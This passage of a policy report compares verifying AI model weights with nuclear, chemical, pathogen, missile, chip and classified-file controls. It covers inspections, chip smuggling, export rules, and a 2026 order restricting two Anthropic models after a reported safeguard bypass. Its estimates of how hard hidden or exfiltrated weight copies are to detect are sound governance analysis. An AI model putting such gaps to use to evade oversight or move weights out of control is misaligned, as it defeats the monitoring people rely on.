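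Even with wider access, inspectors need to know where to look. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had tipped it off. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers that resulted from the country's defeat. Finding undeclared facilities is the task nuclear inspectors have handled worst. Inspectors looking for an unregistered copy of a model's weights would face a similar task without the buildings, particles and purchases that helped nuclear inspectors when they succeeded.

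Baker's conclusions for AI are nevertheless fairly optimistic, because they concern a different problem, which is how to enforce rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would rely on mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log that reveals tampering. Baker argues that two preparations would reduce the main difficulties to ones governments have managed before.

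The first is to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing the data and software on them. Companies and governments will worry about spying, but governments accepted comparable risks with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under New START, a later treaty, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid their design.

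The other preparation is to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers that let it grow. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later expanded to every declared nuclear facility. Improvements that needed only a majority vote came quickly, while those that each country's legislature had to ratify took years longer, and some countries still have not accepted them.

Baker also roughly estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspection or less. This assumes that the rules cover only very large training runs and that ordinary chips offer no way around them. The assumption is reasonable for training a frontier model but fails for running a hidden copy, since four desktop computers can run a model with trillions of parameters.

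### How far the analogy extends

Baker compares chips to uranium, and the comparison fits well. Nobody can copy a chip, so a theft leaves the owner with one fewer. Each chip can have a serial number, which makes chips easier to account for than uranium powder at a processing plant. Baker adds that a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, whereas uranium comes from many places.

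Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring what is easiest to count. The National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of an American study of nuclear monitoring, explains that negotiators long considered warheads unsuitable for direct monitoring because they were small, secret and easy to hide. Treaties instead counted missiles and bombers and assigned a number of warheads to each. Warheads in storage were not limited, and some official US estimates of Russia's total were uncertain by as much as 5,000. The missile limits were still useful because a warhead is much less of a threat without a missile or aircraft to carry it. The reasoning for monitoring chips is similar, but someone with a stored copy of a model needs far less equipment to use it on a small scale.

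Later work on AI verification mostly keeps the part of the analogy that concerns large-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the central task as identifying the models, code and data a country has used for large-scale development and deployment, so that inspectors can test them. Harack and colleagues also start from hardware because it is physical.

For the weights themselves, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using strong security to keep them inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. Many possible rules would require inspectors to monitor every running copy of a model, which is difficult because they would first have to know about every copy. The proposal amounts to giving up on accountancy for weights and relying on containment. It could work if the weights have never left the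 data centre, but it offers no way to find copies elsewhere.

The argument for the analogy is that training resembles enrichment. Both require expensive, specialised equipment, a great deal of electricity and many skilled people, all of which outsiders have a good chance of noticing. A treaty that let inspectors monitor the largest data centres could stop a country from secretly training a new frontier model, much as the IAEA tries to stop secret enrichment. If the most dangerous models have not been trained yet, preventing secret training is the most important protection.

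The argument against the comparison with fissile material is that controlling training does not limit how many copies of the finished weights can be made. An enrichment plant's output is also small and easy to hide, but inspectors who control the plant can limit how much of it exists. Baker's own list of differences supports this argument, since it includes the lack of environmental sampling and the need to verify software, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do. A treaty modelled on nuclear inspection could therefore be strict about new models but do very little about copies of existing ones.

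In one respect, stolen weights are easier to contain than stolen bomb material. Baker describes acquiring the material as the hardest step towards a bomb, with design and assembly relatively simple. But someone who steals weights still needs thousands of chips to use them on a national scale.

A copy of a model's weights is also easier to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* both expect a lot from whistleblowers, and tips led the IAEA to most of the undeclared sites it investigated. But a secret enrichment plant needs builders, engineers, suppliers and guards, any of whom might talk, while one person can copy a model's weights without telling anyone.

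## How weights compare with pathogens, chemicals, missiles and secret files

Governments also try to control missiles, chemical weapons, dangerous pathogens, advanced chips and secret files. How well they succeed depends largely on how much of an item is enough to matter, what makes it detectable, whether any is missing after some is taken, whether outsiders can see anyone making more, and what checks the relevant treaty or law allows. Missiles are the easiest of these items to inspect, and secret files are the hardest.

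### Missiles are large enough to count

An American Minuteman III missile is about 18 metres long and weighs 36 tonnes. Building one takes a large factory, and a satellite can photograph the silo that holds it. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, relied on this visibility. According to NTI, a research group on nuclear and biological threats, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in service. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the launcher limit was meant to stop either country from using spares to exceed the other limits.

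The two countries shared a database of the numbers, types and locations of these items, notified each other of changes and sent inspectors to confirm the entries, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes. A missing missile would have contradicted an entry. The treaty allowed only 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

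A small number of inspections can be enough when only large-scale cheating would matter. Suppose a country breaks the rules at 10% of its bases. Inspectors who choose 18 bases at random have a 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, chance of visiting at least one base that is breaking the rules. If someone hides a single copy of a model in one of 1,000 buildings, inspectors who visit 18 at random have a 1.8% chance of choosing the right one, and they must still recognise the drive that holds the copy. These numbers are illustrative. New START's inspectors could visit only declared sites, and each country relied on satellites to look for undeclared ones.

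New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the United States and Russia have agreed to keep talking about a successor. Each country can still count the other's missile silos by satellite, but nobody can count copies of a model's weights that way.

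### Chemical weapons matter mostly by the tonne

Nerve agents can kill in milligram doses, but armies need tonnes of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets each member keep a total of up to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. That limit is better suited to preventing chemical warfare than terrorism, because terrorists can kill with much less. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin.

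The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspection body, has verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of declared weapons. Eight countries had declared them, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, and a plant in Kentucky processed the last munition, a sarin-filled rocket, on 7 July 2023. Each tonne destroyed reduced the world's stock by a tonne, but an inspector who watches someone erase a copy of a model's weights cannot tell from that whether other copies remain.

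Chemical agents also leave lasting traces. British chemists found breakdown products of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after an attack. Production is harder to recognise because ordinary factories use much of the same equipment and many of the same ingredients. OPCW inspectors therefore visit civilian plants too.

All of this works best for declared stocks. When the United States finished its destruction programme, the Lebanese news site This Is Beirut noted that some states may still have secret reserves. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material in 2013 and gave it up, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Undeclared copies of a model's weights would pose the same problem.

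### A vial can be as hard to find as a drive

On 1 July 2014, staff preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found six vials labelled as variola, the virus that causes smallpox. They were in cardboard boxes with 321 other unclaimed vials, in the back corner of a cold storage room (FDA, 2016). Under international convention, only two places should hold the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a similar facility in Russia (MPR News, *Smallpox virus found in unsecured NIH lab*, 2014). The CDC collected the six vials and later grew live virus from two of them.

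After smallpox was eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed or handed over their samples, but these vials were missed. The National Institutes of Health planned to search all its laboratories for more. The virologist Peter Jahrling doubted that this would be enough. "You could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it," he told Reardon (2014) in *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*. Disorganised scientists might have put samples in unexpected places decades earlier.

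Pathogens are the closest physical comparison to weights because a small sample can grow into a large stock. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours. Viruses multiply too, although they need living cells. Someone can therefore take a little from a vial without leaving a lasting shortfall, and an inspector who measures the stock learns little about how much could exist a week later. A closed vial gives off no radiation and looks like any other, so the inspector has to open it and test the contents.

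Model weights are easier to copy and store than pathogens. Growing a pathogen takes skill and can infect the person doing it, samples can die if not kept cold, and organisms mutate as they multiply. A computer can copy weights exactly, and a drive holding them can be kept in a drawer. But a contagious pathogen can spread by itself once someone releases it, while weights do nothing without hardware to run them.

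The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection regime. One reason is that the ban depends on what the organisms are for. Vaccine makers and medical researchers grow many of the same organisms in the same equipment that a weapons programme would use, so finding an organism rarely proves a violation. Limits on quantity would not help much either, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days.

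The other reason is political. Members negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not reliably catch cheating and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The Soviet Union had already cheated by running a huge secret weapons programme while belonging to the convention, and other governments learned much about it from defectors.

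AI companies would have similar objections to inspectors reading their drives. However, an agreement on the custody of weights would restrict where particular files may be kept, whatever their purpose. An inspector who found an exact copy outside a permitted site could prove a breach by matching its hash, which is simpler than proving why a laboratory grows anthrax.

### Chips are countable, but smugglers still move them

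AI chips can be counted, because nobody can copy them and only a few companies make the advanced ones. The number that matters depends on the use. Eight B300s can run Kimi K3 for a small group, while training a frontier model takes thousands. But a chip fits in a suitcase, and once boxed, it has no signature that distinguishes it from other electronics.

US export controls on chips depend mainly on who buys them and where they are going. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Its members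 had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company.

The set of forbidden chips also changes with policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider, case by case, licences to export chips to China if they fall below two limits. One is a score of 21,000, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The other limit is a memory speed of 6,500 GB per second, which the B300 exceeds but the H200 does not. Sixteen H200s can run Kimi K3, so a Chinese buyer with a licence could legally import enough chips to run it. Chip monitoring can limit the use of hidden weights only if the rules cover the chips that run them.

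### Two hard drives behind a copier

Like weights, secret files are hard to inspect because copying them leaves the originals in place and a drive looks the same whatever is on it.

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, members of a nuclear emergency response team went to secure two hard drives of classified data and found them missing. The FBI believed the drives had probably disappeared in March, according to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000). The team waited nearly three weeks before telling the laboratory's director, John Browne. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* reported that investigators found the drives on 16 June behind a copying machine, in a room they had already searched repeatedly. One official thought that whoever had them had been afraid to come forward.

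Recovering the drives did not show whether anyone had copied the data. Twenty-six people had unrestricted access to the vault, and Browne acknowledged that one of them could have taken the drives home and copied them undetected. Browne said recent security changes had made copying on site impossible, but those changes did not prevent copying elsewhere.

A review by former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton found a "widespread lack of a sense of personal responsibility and accountability for security", according to a summary by the physics organisation AIP. Los Alamos introduced bar codes and sign-out sheets for its drives. It later lost another drive, according to *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*, by the watchdog group POGO. The laboratory at one point told officials that someone had destroyed that drive, but POGO found no evidence of this.

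The largest laptop drives on sale in 2000 held about 30 GB. Kimi K3 would have filled about 50 of them, and someone would have been more likely to notice 50 missing drives. A single memory card can now hold the whole model, so the same bar codes and sign-out sheets would have to track much smaller objects.

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee, a physicist in Los Alamos's weapons design division, moved 806 MB of classified data from a secure computer to an unsecured one in the 1990s. Daté (2000), in *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee*, reported that the FBI also found evidence of copying to 15 tapes in 1993, 1994 and 1997. Each tape held 115 MB, so the 806 MB would have fit on eight. Investigators recovered six tapes and were still missing nine, according to Route Fifty's *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case* (2000).

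The FBI director's *Statement for the Record* described ten tapes that included the exact dimensions and geometry of American nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data*, a chart of the tapes' contents, also lists nuclear test data and the source code of simulation programs. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but never with giving the data to another country. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count. He said that the missing tapes had gone into the trash, and the FBI did not find them.

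Investigators discovered the copying in 1999, about five years after the early transfers, from traces left on the laboratory's computers. There was no shortfall to notice, because the files were still on the secure computer. The FBI and the Energy Department had missed earlier chances to find the copying. A developer's logs could likewise reveal a theft of weights, but an inspector could not rely on them if the developer had made the copy itself.

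Kimi K3's 1.56 TB is almost 2,000 times as much data as Lee transferred. Storing it would have taken about 13,600 of the same tapes, and even the smallest public version (0.33 TB) would have taken about 2,900. The difference matters most on a network. If transfers were limited to 4.8 Mbit/s, copying 1.56 TB would take 30 days, while copying Lee's 806 MB would take 22 minutes.

Part of a secret can be valuable by itself. A single bomb drawing may be worth stealing, and an expert can memorise a key dimension. By contrast, part of a model's weight files is usually of little use, and nobody can memorise billions of numbers. Limiting outgoing data therefore protects weights much better than it protects most secrets.

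### Exporting software as a book

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software. *Machine readable form* (Karn, 1997) quotes a December 1996 regulation under which "a printed book or other printed material setting forth encryption source code" was not subject to the export rules. A floppy disk containing the same code still needed a licence.

The company behind the encryption program PGP printed the program's complete source code in a typeface that scanners can read easily, recalled Hoffman (2020), who worked there at the time, in *The History of Code is Free Speech*. The company's lawyers thought that the US government could not lawfully ban the export of a book. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, activists bought the 12 volumes and took all 6,000 pages to Norway to scan them back into a computer. A copy of the version distributed by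 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already turned up on a server in the Netherlands, presumably through an illegal export.

If each page held 3,000 characters, PGP's printed code came to about 18 MB. At 6 bits per character, a page would hold 2,250 bytes, so printing Kimi K3's weights would take about 690 million pages, or 1.4 million volumes as thick as PGP's. Scanning them at one page per second would take 22 years. Denser printed patterns would reduce the number of pages, but there would be little reason to use paper when a memory card can hold the same files.

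The legal argument may not carry over to weights either. Two US appeals courts later treated source code as constitutionally protected speech, partly because programmers use it to communicate ideas to one another, but nobody can read the ideas in a list of a trillion weights. The case is a better precedent for enforcement, because the software files were small enough for anyone to send abroad and got out despite the export rules.

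### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the parameters of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting them to any country would require a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allies that met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse licences for most other destinations. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on controlled chips.

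The rule defined weights by the amount of training rather than by file size. Quantizing a model shrinks its file but does not reduce the computation used to train it, so a 4-bit copy needed a licence just as the BF16 original did. The rule also specifically covered foreign models that someone had later quantized or trained further.

The threshold was still a poor measure of a model's ability. At six operations per token for each active parameter, a model with 104 billion active parameters would need to train on 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, more than ten times the 15.1 trillion used to train the largest K2-Horizon model before its later stages. A model like Kimi K3 could therefore come close to the frontier while staying well below the threshold.

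The rule did not apply to open weights, or to closed models less capable than the best open one. The National Law Review pointed out that this let the threshold rise as developers published better models. This made sense as export policy, because controlling a model is pointless if anyone can download a better one. But it would not suit an agreement meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because publishing one strong model would exempt weaker closed models.

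The bureau warned that stolen weights could go anywhere in the world "instantaneously". That was an exaggeration, since a 1.56 TB copy takes 3.5 hours at 1 Gbit/s, but the rule itself had no way to detect such a transfer. It relied mainly on exporters applying for licences and on security measures where companies stored the weights. Cloud providers were also supposed to ask questions if they trained a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the allied countries.

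A cloud provider could hardly overlook a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy 1,000 eight-chip servers for nearly four months if each server performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Moving the finished weights is much harder to notice. If the customer downloaded them legally in the United States and an employee then carried them abroad, the provider would see only the download. Investigators would need logs, a witness or a search of the right device to discover the illegal export.

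Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that officials had been told not to enforce the rule but had not yet published a formal repeal. The regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade reference site that last checked them for updates on 26 August 2026, still referred to the classification 4E091.

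### The June 2026 order on access to two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them.

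The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), this one was far broader because it applied to foreigners everywhere. The 2025 rule had exempted foreign employees of companies based in the United States or allied countries.

The 2025 rule restricted where weight files could go but placed no new limits on using a model over the internet. The 2026 letter treated such use as an export, even though the files never left Anthropic's or its cloud providers' computers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as an unprecedented use of export law. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an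 export unless technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restrictions. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models after reassessing the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

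A breach of this order would have been fairly easy to notice, because any customer could check whether the models still worked and Anthropic had records of who used them. After the partial reopening, a foreign user might still have hidden behind an American account, but the requests would have gone through Anthropic's computers. In practice, the order could not have stopped someone from running a stolen copy of the weights on their own hardware while Anthropic's service was off.

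| Item | Amount that matters | Signature | Does taking some leave a shortfall? | Can outsiders see production? | What the treaty or law checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and launchers | Dozens | Large objects and silos, visible from orbit | Yes | Usually | New START: numbers, types and locations, until 2026 |
| Chemical agents | Tonnes for war, litres for one attack | Chemical traces that can last for years | Yes | Partly, as civilian plants look similar | Declared stocks, their destruction, and civilian plants |
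| Pathogens | One vial | None until someone tests a sample | Not a lasting one | Rarely | No routine inspections |
| AI chips | Eight for a small group, thousands for training | Power use and heat, only when running | Yes | Yes, at a few manufacturers | Buyers and destinations |
| Secret files | Sometimes one page; 806 MB in Lee's case | None in storage | No, if someone copies them | No | Who has access and where registered drives are |
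| Encryption source code | About 18 MB for PGP | None in storage | No | No | Electronic exports, but not printed books |
| Model weights | One working copy, about 0.3 to 20 TB | None in storage; a large transfer on a monitored network | No | Training, but not copying | 2025 rule: exports of some closed weights, never enforced; 2026 order: foreign access to two models, for 18 days |
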